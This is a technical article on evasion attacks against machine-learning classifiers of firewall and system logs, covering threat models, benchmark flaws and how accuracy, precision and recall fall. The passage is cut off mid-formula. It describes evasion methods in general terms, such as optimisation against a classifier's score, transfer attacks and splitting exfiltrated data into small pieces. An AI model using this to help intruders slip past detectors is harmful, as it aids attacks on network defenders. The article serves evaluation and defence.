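# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers of firewall and system logs: how far accuracy, precision and recall fall

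## Log classifiers, evasion attacks and the scores used to judge them

A firewall sits between a computer network and the outside world and passes or blocks each connection according to a list of rules. It also keeps a log, a file with one entry, or log record, per connection. Operating systems and applications keep logs of logins, errors and programs starting or stopping. Logs were first used for troubleshooting, and investigators now also use them to trace how an intruder got in. A busy network produces far more records than anyone can read, so researchers sort them with machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label records. Some classifiers reproduce the firewall's own decision to pass or block, while others flag intrusions. Accuracy above 95% is common, and 99% is not unusual on firewall logs.

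An evasion attack is a change to malicious activity, made after a classifier is trained, that leads the classifier to label the activity harmless. Researchers usually test a classifier by setting aside part of the data, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out records it labels correctly. The held-out records may well include attacks, but nobody altered them to get past this classifier. A score of 99% on such data therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would detect attacks altered to evade it.

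### What the logs contain

Much of the work on firewall logs uses one public file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Internet Firewall Data* (2019), which holds 65,532 records from a university's firewall. Each record consists of eleven numbers and an action. Here are two records in that format, both fictitious:

| Field | Allowed connection | Dropped connection | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
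| Source port | 51,514 | 50,320 | Port on the machine that opened the connection |
| Destination port | 443 | 445 | Port it tried to reach |
| NAT source port | 23,871 | 0 | Source port after translation |
| NAT destination port | 443 | 0 | Destination port after translation |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 66 | Total in both directions |
| Bytes sent | 1,200 | 66 | |
| Bytes received | 4,800 | 0 | |
| Packets | 20 | 1 | Total in both directions |
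| Packets sent | 9 | 1 | |
| Packets received | 11 | 0 | |
| Elapsed time | 31 | 0 | Length of the session in seconds |
| Action | allow | drop | The firewall's decision |

A port is a number that identifies the program or service at one end of a connection. Encrypted web pages, for example, usually use port 443. Under network address translation (NAT), the firewall replaces an internal machine's address and port with its own before sending traffic out, and the log records the port numbers from before and after. The translated ports in the dropped connection are zero because the firewall discarded the packet before translation.

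The action can take four values, which Efeoğlu and Tuna define in *Classification of Firewall Log Files with Different Algorithms*. "Allow" lets the traffic through. "Deny" blocks it and applies the refusal set in the firewall for that application. "Drop" discards it without notifying the sender, while "reset-both" sends a message to both ends that closes the connection. In studies of this file, the action is the label and the other eleven fields are the input. Data sets built for intrusion detection have a different label, attack or harmless, which someone has to supply from outside the log.

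The public file comes from a Palo Alto 5020 firewall. Palo Alto Networks' *Traffic Log Fields* lists more than forty fields for such a log, including the addresses at both ends, the user, the application, the name of the rule that applied and the reason the session ended, but the file gives a classifier only ports, volumes and duration. Other makers log different fields. A sample line in Cisco's documentation has ports, an action, and packets and bytes in each direction, but it has no translated ports, and the elapsed time has to be computed from two timestamps. Efeoğlu and Tuna complain that firewall logs have no standard format. Flow records, the summaries of single connections that network monitoring tools produce, are close enough in form to firewall logs that experiments on them are relevant here too.

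System logs are harder to put into a table, because their records are sentences. The usual remedy is to reduce each message to a log template, the fixed part that remains after a parser takes out the values that vary. Take four fictitious messages from a server that accepts remote logins:

| Message | Template |
|---|---|
| Failed password for root from 192.0.2.7 port 40122 | A: Failed password for USER from ADDRESS port PORT |
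| Failed password for root from 192.0.2.7 port 40125 | A |
| Accepted password for root from 192.0.2.7 port 40131 | B: Accepted password for USER from ADDRESS port PORT |
| Session opened for user root | C: Session opened for user USER |

For large systems, parsers generate the templates automatically. They typically filter the messages with a few custom rules, group similar ones and keep what each group has in common. Efeoğlu and Tuna survey several variants, including parsers that treat frequent word combinations as templates and one attempt to parse logs with ChatGPT.

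### From record to label

A classifier takes a fixed list of numbers, known as features. For the four login messages, the simplest features are counts of each template within a stretch of the log, here two of A, one of B and one of C. Counts lose the order of the messages, which matters because two failures followed by a success look much more like password guessing than a success followed by two failures. Detectors that need the order take the sequence A, A, B, C as input.

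Firewall records are already numbers, but they vary widely in scale because most connections are small and a few are enormous. In *Optimal Feature Selection for Firewall Log Analysis Using Machine Learning*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced each volume and time value $x$ with $\log(1+x)$. With natural logarithms, the 6,000 bytes of the allowed connection above become 8.7 and the 66 bytes of the dropped one become 4.2. They also added five features computed from the others: the average number of bytes per packet, two flags for translated ports equal to zero, and the range into which each port falls (0–1023 for well-known services, 1024–49151 for registered ones, and the rest for temporary use). In *Machine Learning Approach on Multiclass Classification of Internet Firewall Log Files*, Rahman, Tasnim and colleagues (2023) instead rescaled the features to have equal variance.

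The two most common classifiers in this field process such lists quite differently. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which is a series of yes/no tests on the features. A tree might first test whether the translated source port is zero and, if not, whether the connection carried more than 5,000 bytes. Each answer leads to another test or to a label. For each test, the training algorithm picks the feature and cut-off that best separate the labels. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data, so a forest combines many trees that are deliberately made different. Rahman and colleagues describe training each tree on its own random sample of the records and considering only a random selection of the features at each test. To classify a new record, the forest takes a majority vote or an average across all the trees. If 88 out of 100 trees label the record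 harmless, the majority vote classifies it as harmless. Because a tree only compares values with cut-offs, taking logarithms of the features or rescaling them barely affects it.

k-nearest neighbours (kNN) involves hardly any training. The program stores the labelled records, and when a new record $\mathbf{x}$ arrives it computes the distance to every stored record $\mathbf{z}$, most often the Euclidean distance:

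$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z})=\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-z_j)^2}$$

A $k$-nearest-neighbours classifier gives a new record the most common label among the $k$ labelled records closest to it. If $k=5$ and four of the five neighbours are attacks, the record is classified as an attack. The scale of the features matters a great deal. On raw numbers, a difference of 3,000 bytes puts two connections a hundred times further apart than a difference of 30 seconds, so byte counts would determine nearly every comparison.

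The evasion experiments also use several other classifiers. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature value occurs with each label and multiplies the probabilities as if the features were independent. The version Han and colleagues used records only whether each value is zero, so six thousand bytes and six million are the same input. Gradient-boosted trees are also collections of decision trees, but training adds them one at a time, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights. Sequence detectors, which are used on system logs, learn which log template tends to follow which and raise an alarm when an unlikely one comes next.

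### What counts as evasion

Suppose a classifier has learned to flag connections that send a lot of data out of the network. An intruder may evade it by sending the stolen files in many small portions. This changes the byte count, packet count and elapsed time in every record, and each record may then resemble ordinary use. The intruder has changed the traffic itself, and the firewall still logs it accurately.

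Poisoning, unlike evasion, targets the training data. For instance, the attacker may add malicious records labelled as harmless, so that the classifier learns to misclassify similar records. Tampering with stored logs requires no machine learning. An intruder who has taken over the log server can delete or rewrite entries, and even an accurate classifier will then work from false input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) leaves attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity. Log tampering fits there, though the taxonomy does not list it.

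NIST traces the idea of evasion back to theoretical work of 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004, in which researchers showed that small changes to a message could get it past a linear classifier. The general method came in 2013, when two groups found it independently. One of them published Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the later date is that of a reposted copy). They start from the fact that most classifiers compute a score $g(\mathbf{x})$ for each input and call it malicious if the score is zero or more. For a random forest one can take $g$ to be the share of trees that vote "attack", minus one half. The attacker begins with a malicious input $\mathbf{x}^0$ and looks for the altered version with the lowest score:

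$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}}\; g(\mathbf{x}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}^0)\le d_{\max}$$

The limit $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed in the attack. It represents the effort or loss of function that the attacker will accept. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could always evade a detector by doing nothing malicious.

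Biggio and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Each feature was the number of times a certain keyword occurred in the file. The attack could only add keywords, since removing content tends to break a PDF. Each classifier was set to flag 0.5% of the harmless files. A linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary between the classes, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. The attack was at first much less effective against neural networks, partly because it follows the slope of $g$ downhill and stalls where $g$ is flat. When the researchers added a term that pulls the altered file towards known harmless ones, the attack got past the neural networks far more often.

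In that experiment, $d_{\max}=0$ is the ordinary test under benign conditions, where the held-out data includes attacks but nobody has altered it to fool the classifier. Any budget above zero gives adversarial conditions. Biggio and colleagues consider the ordinary test unsuitable for judging security because it assumes that future data will resemble past data, and an adversary has a strong incentive to violate that assumption. The experiment used PDF files rather than logs, and the downhill method needs a smooth $g$, which random forests and kNN don't provide because their scores jump in steps. The researchers expected that search heuristics could extend the attack to decision trees and nearest neighbours, but did not test this.

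### The attacker's goal, knowledge and powers

A figure for accuracy under attack means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the experimenters assumed. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and later work has largely done the same.

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to get the classifier to label a malicious input harmless. An input that barely crosses the decision boundary succeeds, but the defender could catch it again by shifting the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore aims for a score well on the harmless side.

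An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of classifier, the trained model itself, and the labels the model gives to inputs the attacker chooses. Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has the trained model, with one who knows only the features and the type of classifier. The second attacker collects some similar data, trains a substitute on it and attacks the substitute, hoping that the result will also work on the original. This is now known as a transfer attack. With a substitute trained on just 100 files, labelled by querying the real classifier, it succeeded only slightly less often than the attack with perfect knowledge, so keeping the model secret gave the defender very little protection.

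Most papers now use the terms white-box and black-box. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. It calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Everything in between is gray-box, including the limited-knowledge attacker with the substitute model. A log classifier's alerts go to the defender, so an outsider usually cannot see its verdicts the way a customer of an online service could, and may have to guess them or rely on a substitute model.

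NIST also sorts attacks by capability. Evasion requires control over the data that the deployed model receives, whereas poisoning through data requires control over the training set. For logs, a harder question is how directly the attacker controls that input. Many experimenters use feature-level attacks, in which they edit the features themselves, for example by changing a byte count in the table from 6,000 to 4,000. In a traffic-level attack, they alter real packets or commands and then recompute the features. The two can differ a lot because fields depend on each other. Bytes sent and bytes received must add up to total bytes, so an attack that edits only one of these fields produces a record that no firewall would write. Biggio and colleagues listed such dependencies among the limits on an attacker.

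Real attackers may not use optimisation to evade classifiers. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had manipulated to evade it by cropping, masking and blurring images. A white-box result on a log classifier is therefore best read as a worst case, not as a forecast of what the average intruder will achieve.

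NIST is still revising its vocabulary. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of a new edition, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. The draft still groups attacks by the life-cycle stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### The scores

All the usual scores come from one small table, the confusion matrix, which sets the true labels against the classifier's. Imagine 10,000 records, of which 100 belong to attacks:

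| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless | 99 false positives (FP) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) |

From these four counts one computes:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Accuracy is the share of all records that the classifier labels correctly, 98.96% in this example. Recall, which many papers call the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of real attacks that it flags, 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags, 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real attacks. It is only 49%, so about half of the alarms are false. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of attacks among all records, is so low that 1% of the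 harmless records outnumber 95% of the attacks.

A program that never flags anything would score 99% on the same data, slightly better than this detector, with a recall of zero.

The public firewall file is a real example of this, with 37,640 "allow" records and only 54 "reset-both" records. Because the file has four labels, one computes precision and recall for each label by treating it as positive and the other three as negative. Efeoğlu and Tuna's random forest mislabelled only 126 records, an accuracy of about 99.8%, but it missed 35 of the 54 "reset-both" records. Their naive Bayes classifier found 12 of the 54 and wrongly put the same label on about 1,900 other records. Its false-positive rate for that label was only 2.9%, but its precision was 0.6%.

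Some authors therefore also report a macro-average, which gives every label the same weight however few records it has, or the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, which is low whenever either is low. These help, but readers have to check how the authors handled labels that the classifier never assigns, for which precision is zero divided by zero. Han and colleagues set it to zero, and Efeoğlu and Tuna leave the cell empty. Rahman and colleagues report a precision of 1 and a recall of 0 on "reset-both" for all four of their classifiers, presumably because they set undefined precision to 1. A complete failure to find a rare label can therefore count as a precision of 1 in one paper's average and 0 in another's.

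## Tests without an attacker: what high scores on firewall and system logs measure

In tests without an attacker, random forests and kNN correctly label more than 99% of the records in the public firewall file. These scores are a poor baseline for measuring what an attacker can do, because the classifiers mostly recognise what the firewall has already done to a connection. The best-known system-log benchmarks have a related problem, because their labels mark machine failures, whether or not anyone broke in.

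### Three classifiers on the public firewall file

Han and colleagues compared random forest, kNN and naive Bayes, then corrected their own experiment. In the first version, from 2021, they searched for the combination of fields that gave each classifier the highest accuracy. They scored every combination by five-fold cross-validation on the whole file, which means splitting the records into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, repeating until each part has been tested, and averaging the scores. They then reported the best combination's score from those same five parts. This overstates accuracy, because the combination that scores highest among many usually does so partly by luck with those particular records.

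For the November 2026 version, they split the file into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) records, with the same mix of labels in each. The search compared combinations on the validation records only. Afterwards, they retrained each classifier on the training and validation records together and measured it once on the test set.

They found a second leak. In the file, 8,362 records (12.8%) are exact copies of another record, including its label. After a random split, 2,365 of the 13,107 test records also appeared in the training set, and a classifier can get those right by memorizing the training records. So the researchers repeated the experiment on a version without copies, which also included the logarithms and the five computed features described earlier.

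Accuracy hardly changed. The random forest scored 99.87% under the old protocol, 99.84% under the new one, and 99.90% without copies. The corresponding figures for kNN are 99.78%, 99.76% and 99.83%. Han and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either leak, because the software and the features also changed. They suggest that the copies did little harm because 6,945 of them are "deny" records, which are already easy to separate by port and volume. Copies may do more harm in other data sets. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the 46.8 million records in an intrusion data set from internet-connected devices are exact duplicates.

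The macro-averages look quite different from the accuracy:

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall | "Reset-both" records found, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies, all 11 fields | Random forest | 99.78% | 99.75% | 83.91% | 4 |
| | kNN | 99.37% | 74.43% | 74.60% | 0 |
| | Naive Bayes | 79.80% | 38.28% | 49.77% | 0 |
| With copies, selected fields | Random forest | 99.84% | 95.65% | 86.26% | 5 |
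| | kNN | 99.76% | 96.66% | 90.72% | 7 |
| | Naive Bayes | 80.19% | 38.39% | 49.94% | 0 |
| Without copies, selected features | Random forest | 99.90% | 97.11% | 93.06% | 8 |
| | kNN | 99.83% | 99.74% | 79.40% | 2 |
| | Naive Bayes | 98.91% | 73.71% | 73.23% | 0 |

The last column follows from the macro-recall, given that about 11 of the file's 54 "reset-both" records fell into each test set. With all eleven fields, kNN labelled 99.37% of the records correctly but found none of the "reset-both" records. A classifier that misses every record with one of the four labels can't exceed a macro-recall of 75%, and kNN scored just under that.

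The column also shows that these averages depend on very few records. Classifying one more or one fewer "reset-both" record correctly shifts macro-recall by 2.3 percentage points. On the version without copies, feature selection raised the forest's macro-F1 from 81.9% to 94.9%, a difference of about six records. If a forest finds 5 of 11 "reset-both" records, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from roughly 17% to 77%. Part of kNN's gain may not come from the search. Han and colleagues ran kNN on unscaled values, so dropping fields with a large range, such as source ports, would have helped anyway.

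Han and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier uses only whether each value is zero, so it can barely distinguish denied connections from dropped ones by the original fields. "Allow" and "deny" together make up 80.3% of the file, so labelling almost every dropped connection "deny" gives an accuracy of 80%. The computed features include a port range coded as zero for well-known ports. With it, even this classifier can separate most dropped connections from denied ones, and its accuracy rises to 98–99%.

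Efeoğlu and Tuna used ten-fold cross-validation on the same file without removing the copies. Their kNN made 258 errors, for an accuracy of about 99.6%, but missed 46 of the 54 "reset-both" records. Their naive Bayes reached 96.6%, so it must have used more than the zeros.

Figures from different papers on this file are hard to compare. One group merged "reset-both" into "deny", which removes the hardest label. Han and colleagues list another group's earlier results as 98.29% accuracy and 99.99% recall, but these figures can't both cover all four labels. Accuracy is the average of the labels' recalls, weighted by their number of records, so it can't be lower than the lowest recall.

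### A label that the firewall wrote itself

All of these classifiers predict what the firewall did with a connection. If a firewall blocks a misconfigured printer and lets through an intruder with a stolen password, a classifier that labels the printer "deny" and the intruder "allow" is counted as correct both times. At best, the 99.8% score shows that the classifier has learned to imitate one university's firewall rules.

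It doesn't quite show that either, because the firewall fills in several fields only after it has decided what to do with the connection. When it blocks a connection, no reply comes back, the session has no duration and there is nothing to translate. Han and colleagues found that bytes received and packets received are zero in 99.9% of "deny" records and all "drop" records, but in only 9.8% of "allow" records. Elapsed time and the translated source port are zero in practically every blocked connection, but in only 1.0% and 1.5% of allowed ones, respectively. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the fields without explaining when the firewall records each, so users have to work this out from the values.

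Efeoğlu and Tuna's results for a decision stump, a decision tree with a single test, show how much one such field reveals. The stump had the worst accuracy of all their classifiers, 79.68%, because one test can't tell four labels apart. But it correctly identified whether the firewall let the connection through in about 99.4% of records, with only 387 errors. Efeoğlu and Tuna don't name the field it used, but elapsed time is the likely candidate, because the stump missed 385 allowed connections, or 1.0% of them, and the same share of allowed connections had an elapsed time of zero.

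The file lacks some of the information that the firewall's rules use. Nine combinations of values, covering 46 records, occur with more than one label, mostly "deny" and "drop". The firewall presumably distinguished those connections by their addresses or applications.

Despite all this, researchers use the file for intrusion detection. In *Anomaly-based intrusion detection leveraging optimized firewall log analysis*, Tran, Dam and colleagues (2025) trained five tree-based classifiers on 70% of it and tested them on the rest. A decision tree did best, with 99.45% accuracy, and they built a live detector around it, meant to catch port scans and floods of traffic. The detector takes the destination port, the amount of data and the number of packets, and returns "allow" or "deny". Blocked connections in the training data are small because the firewall cut them off, but an attack that the firewall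 hasn't yet blocked may be larger.

Dam (2026), in *FW-Flow*, republished the same records with 30 additional computed features and recommends them for uses including anomaly detection. About 43% of these records last zero seconds. The blocked connections and the 1% of allowed connections with no duration also add up to about 43% of the records.

Label leakage inflates a classifier's score and, more seriously, makes evasion tests misleading. Suppose an experimenter changes a dropped connection's elapsed time from 0 to 31 seconds and its bytes received from 0 to 4,800, and the classifier now labels it "allow". Accuracy has fallen, but the firewall still dropped the connection, and no intruder could have produced those values because the firewall writes them after blocking. The fall in accuracy shows how heavily the classifier relied on those two fields but does not measure how many attacks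 would get through.

### Attacks inserted into a real firewall log

Measuring recall for attacks requires records labelled as attacks. In *Comparative Analysis of Anomaly Detection Approaches in Firewall Logs*, Komadina, Kovačević and colleagues (2024) obtained these by adding attacks to a real log from a firewall in the control network of an electricity transmission operator. The log grew by about twelve million records a day. Of the original records, they kept only the accepted connections, reasoning that the firewall had already dealt with the others, and assumed that those they kept were harmless.

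The researchers then used a laboratory to run several kinds of port scan, which probe machines for open services, and a series of failed remote-desktop logins that ended in a successful one. They recorded the packets, converted them into the firewall's log format, substituted addresses from the real network and merged the records into the log in time order. One day's log then contained 2,327 attack records among 8.4 million, or 0.028%. The usable fields were time, addresses, ports and protocol. Every record had the same firewall action, so a classifier could not identify attacks by whether the firewall had blocked them.

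A single record of a scan looks much like any other connection, so the researchers also grouped the records. The finer of the two groupings they used for labelled training merged all connections with the same hour, addresses, destination port and protocol into one entry, and added the number of connections and the variety of source ports. The coarser one ignored the destination port as well. They trained on labelled days and tested on another day:

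| Classifier | Recall, finer grouping | Precision, finer grouping | Recall, coarser grouping | Precision, coarser grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.9% | 99.8% | 64.1% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Kernel naive Bayes | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 69.1% |

Kernel naive Bayes estimates the shape of each feature's distribution from the data instead of assuming one. The researchers used kNN only without labels, as an outlier detector that gives a high score to records far from their neighbours. It did poorly, like the twelve other unsupervised methods they tried. With one grouping, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.06, compared with 1 for a perfect detector and 0.0006 for random guessing.

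Komadina and colleagues' random forest missed 13% of the attack entries. Its accuracy was still about 99.84% if the test day was about as large as the days for which they give counts, with roughly 1,400 attack entries among 118,000. Han and colleagues' random forest had the same accuracy, to two decimal places, on the university file, but their experiment could not have measured the share of attack entries missed.

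The false-alarm rate that Komadina and colleagues report for kernel naive Bayes is too low. They put its 101 false alarms at about 0.0009% and count this as meeting a proposed limit of one false alarm per 100,000 events. That percentage would require about eleven million entries, close to a full day's log before any filtering or grouping. But the classifier judged grouped entries, and the rate is closer to 0.09% of the roughly 118,000 grouped entries on a listed day.

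There is also some reason to doubt the recall. The number of inserted records is identical on both listed days, which suggests that the researchers inserted the same recordings each time. If so, the classifier was tested on the same scans it was trained on. The researchers had already left out the addresses because models overfitted when given them. They say their experiments aren't enough to validate the quality of the synthetic logs. They also describe how a stealthy intruder would contact only machines that the infected one normally communicates with, but nobody adjusted the scans to evade a particular classifier. The scores therefore still describe benign conditions, although the label is far better.

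### System logs whose labels mean failure

Research on system logs relies heavily on two old collections. HDFS holds 11.2 million messages from more than 200 rented machines running Hadoop, a system that stores large files in blocks across many computers. BGL holds 4.7 million messages that a Blue Gene/L supercomputer logged over seven months. Scores on both are often close to perfect.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) looked into why in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*. They divided HDFS into 575,061 sessions, one per block, and BGL into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, and counted how often each log template occurs in each session or window. The HDFS sessions have only 589 distinct sets of counts. After a random 70/30 split, 99.95% of the HDFS test sessions and 88% of the BGL test windows had exactly the same counts as one in the training data.

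They then trained six classifiers, with the same settings throughout, on two kinds of split. For HDFS, the stricter split put all sessions with identical counts on the same side, so that every pattern in the test was new. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the windows and tested on the last 30%, as a real detector would have to. These are the mean F1 scores over five runs:

| Input and classifier | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
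|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template counts, random forest | 0.998 | 0.808 | 0.984 | 0.400 |
| Template counts, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.976 | 0.423 |
| Template counts, gradient-boosted trees | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.989 | 0.396 |
| Template order, neural network | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.916 | 0.282 |
| Template wording, logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.792 | 0.870 | 0.267 |
| Template wording, gradient-boosted trees | 0.998 | 0.318 | 0.955 | 0.492 |

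Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, is the simplest of these methods. Its score was mediocre on the random HDFS split but the highest when the patterns were new. The HDFS results depend a lot on which patterns are in the test set. For example, the forest's 0.808 has a standard deviation of 0.259 across the five runs.

On BGL, much of the trouble probably comes from changes in the log. Of its 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appear in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of them. A classifier that counts templates can only count these as "unknown". Results also vary with the test period. Xiao and colleagues also trained on everything up to a cutoff and tested on the next tenth of the log. Gradient-boosted trees on template counts reached an average precision of 0.90 on one such tenth and 0.38 on the next. (Average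 precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and a random ranking scores about the base rate.) Transferring a detector from HDFS to BGL gave even worse results.

The drop need not be this large. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.870 on a chronological split of BGL, using a detector that combines template order with a comparison of how often one template follows another. That is far above any chronological-split score in the table, though the model and set-up differ. Even so, the forest fell from 0.984 to 0.400 without an attack.

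The labels mark failures and alerts, not attacks. According to *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025), Hadoop experts judged which HDFS blocks had gone wrong. In BGL, a window counts as anomalous if it contains at least one line marked as an alert. Xiao and colleagues therefore call their task screening for failures and alerts, and assume that nobody has interfered with the logs. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and copies files may cause no failure and trigger no alert, in which case the session counts as normal. A failing disk counts as an anomaly, but it doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection. A recall of 99% on HDFS therefore doesn't estimate the share of intrusions a detector would find. For attack scenarios, Xiao and colleagues point to CAShift, a benchmark that contains attacks on cloud systems.

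### What a clean score needs before one can measure a loss

The loss from evasion is the recall on a set of attacks minus the recall on the same attacks after the attacker has altered them. This difference is meaningful only if the labels come from someone who knows which records belong to attacks, and the fields contain what the detector would see when it has to act. The four-action file meets neither condition, and HDFS and BGL do not meet the first.

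Leaks between training and test data distort the measured loss in recall from evasion as well as the clean score. Suppose a test set has 100 attack records, 40 of which have an exact copy in the training data. The classifier catches all 40 because it has memorized them, and 45 of the other 60, so its recall is 85%. An attacker then changes every record slightly, and the only effect is that the 40 no longer match their copies. The classifier now catches three out of four of them, the same rate as for the rest, so recall falls to 75% and the experimenter reports a ten-point loss to evasion. Without the copies in the training data, recall would have been 75% both before and after the attack.

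Removing exact copies solves only part of the problem. Talukdar and colleagues require that the log parser, the list of known templates, all scaling constants and the alarm threshold come from the training and validation data alone, and that templates first seen in the test data be treated as unknown. Tests with inserted attacks must also keep recordings of the same scan from appearing in both the training and test data.

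The clean and attacked scores should also come from the same period and use a threshold fixed in advance. If the clean score comes from a random split and the altered attacks run against logs from a later month, the difference between the scores includes the drop that the passage of time alone would have caused. On BGL, that drop was more than half of the F1 score.

Finally, a test set needs enough attacks to measure recall reliably. Han and colleagues' test set has only 11 "reset-both" records, so changing one label moves recall by nine points. With Komadina and colleagues' 1,411 attack entries, it moves recall by 0.07 points, but those entries come from a handful of recorded scans and logins. A classifier that misses one entry of a scan will probably miss many similar ones, so the uncertainty is much larger than it would be with 1,411 independent entries.

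## Calculation and theory: how evasion lowers each score and why random forests and kNN can be evaded

An evasion attack lowers recall directly, but its effect on accuracy and precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The same evasion can lower a detector's accuracy by 29 percentage points on one test set and by less than 0.1 points on another. How easily an attacker can lower recall depends on the classifier. In a random forest, one field may determine many of the trees' votes, and in kNN, a few stray training records may determine a label.

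### How far accuracy and precision fall

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Dividing the counts in the confusion matrix by the number of records gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi R+(1-\pi)(1-F)\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

An attacker who alters only malicious records lowers recall from $R$ to $R'$ and leaves $F$ unchanged. The second term of the accuracy covers only harmless records, so it stays the same, and accuracy falls by $\pi(R-R')$, the base rate times the fall in recall.

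Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 records belong to attacks and that the false-positive rate is 1% both before and after the evasion, which makes 90 false alarms each time. Before the evasion, the classifier flags 980 attacks, a recall of 98%. Afterwards it flags 400, a recall of 40%. Correct labels drop from 9,890 to 9,310, so accuracy falls from 98.9% to 93.1%, a tenth of the 58-point fall in recall. Precision falls from 91.6% (980 of 1,070 alarms) to 81.6% (400 of 490). Accuracy and precision can therefore look acceptable even when the classifier misses 60% of attacks.

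The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. In its last column, the attacker also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%.

| Share of attacks | Score | Before | After evasion | After evasion and extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Accuracy | 98.5% | 69.5% | 67.5% |
| | Precision | 99.0% | 97.6% | 88.9% |
| 1 in 10 | Accuracy | 98.9% | 93.1% | 89.5% |
| | Precision | 91.6% | 81.6% | 47.1% |
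| 1 in 1,000 | Accuracy | 98.999% | 98.941% | 94.945% |
| | Precision | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

Accuracy falls by 29 points when half the records are attacks, but by only 0.058 points when one record in a thousand is an attack. The smaller drop would not be visible after the rounding used in most papers.

Evasion lowers precision more when attacks are rare, the opposite of its effect on accuracy. Precision depends on the ratio of true to false alarms, which shrinks by the same factor as recall, here to 41% of its earlier value. On the balanced test set, the number of true alarms for every false one fell from 98 to 40, so nearly all alarms are still true. When one record in a thousand is an attack, the number of false alarms for every true one rises from ten to 25. A balanced test set therefore overstates how much accuracy would fall on a real network and understates the fall in precision.

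Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still don't have a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same problem in a detector for malicious commands. The detector produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to the rarity of malicious commands. They still prefer to have analysts sort through false alarms than to risk missing attacks.

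Some popular performance summaries, such as the ROC curve, leave out the base rate $\pi$. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither depends on $\pi$. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with artificial data and a class ratio of 1 to 100, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is too low for many security uses. The paper also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including unsuitable performance measures, and finds at least three in each.

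The accuracy formula also gives the fall in recall when the fall in accuracy is known. If accuracy falls by ten points on a test set where 20% of the records are attacks, recall has fallen by 50 points. Even if every attack gets through, accuracy can't fall below $(1-\pi)(1-F)$, which is 89.1% in the example with 1,000 attacks. If a paper reports a lower figure for such a test, the attack must have affected harmless records too.

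Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, mainly report recall for their attacks on detectors in car networks, reasoning that the attacker leaves harmless traffic alone. That reasoning holds when the classifier handles each record separately. But several of their detectors classify each packet using the 39 before it, so an altered packet also affects the classification of the harmless packets that follow. The same could happen with a window of 100 system-log lines, or with a firewall entry that merges an hour of connections. Alterations also don't always lower recall, since they sometimes made attacks easier to detect when the attacker didn't have the real model.

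An attacker may also want false alarms, to bury the real ones. One way is to send harmless connections that resemble attacks. If this raises the false-positive rate to $F'$, accuracy falls by

$$\pi(R-R')+(1-\pi)(F'-F)$$

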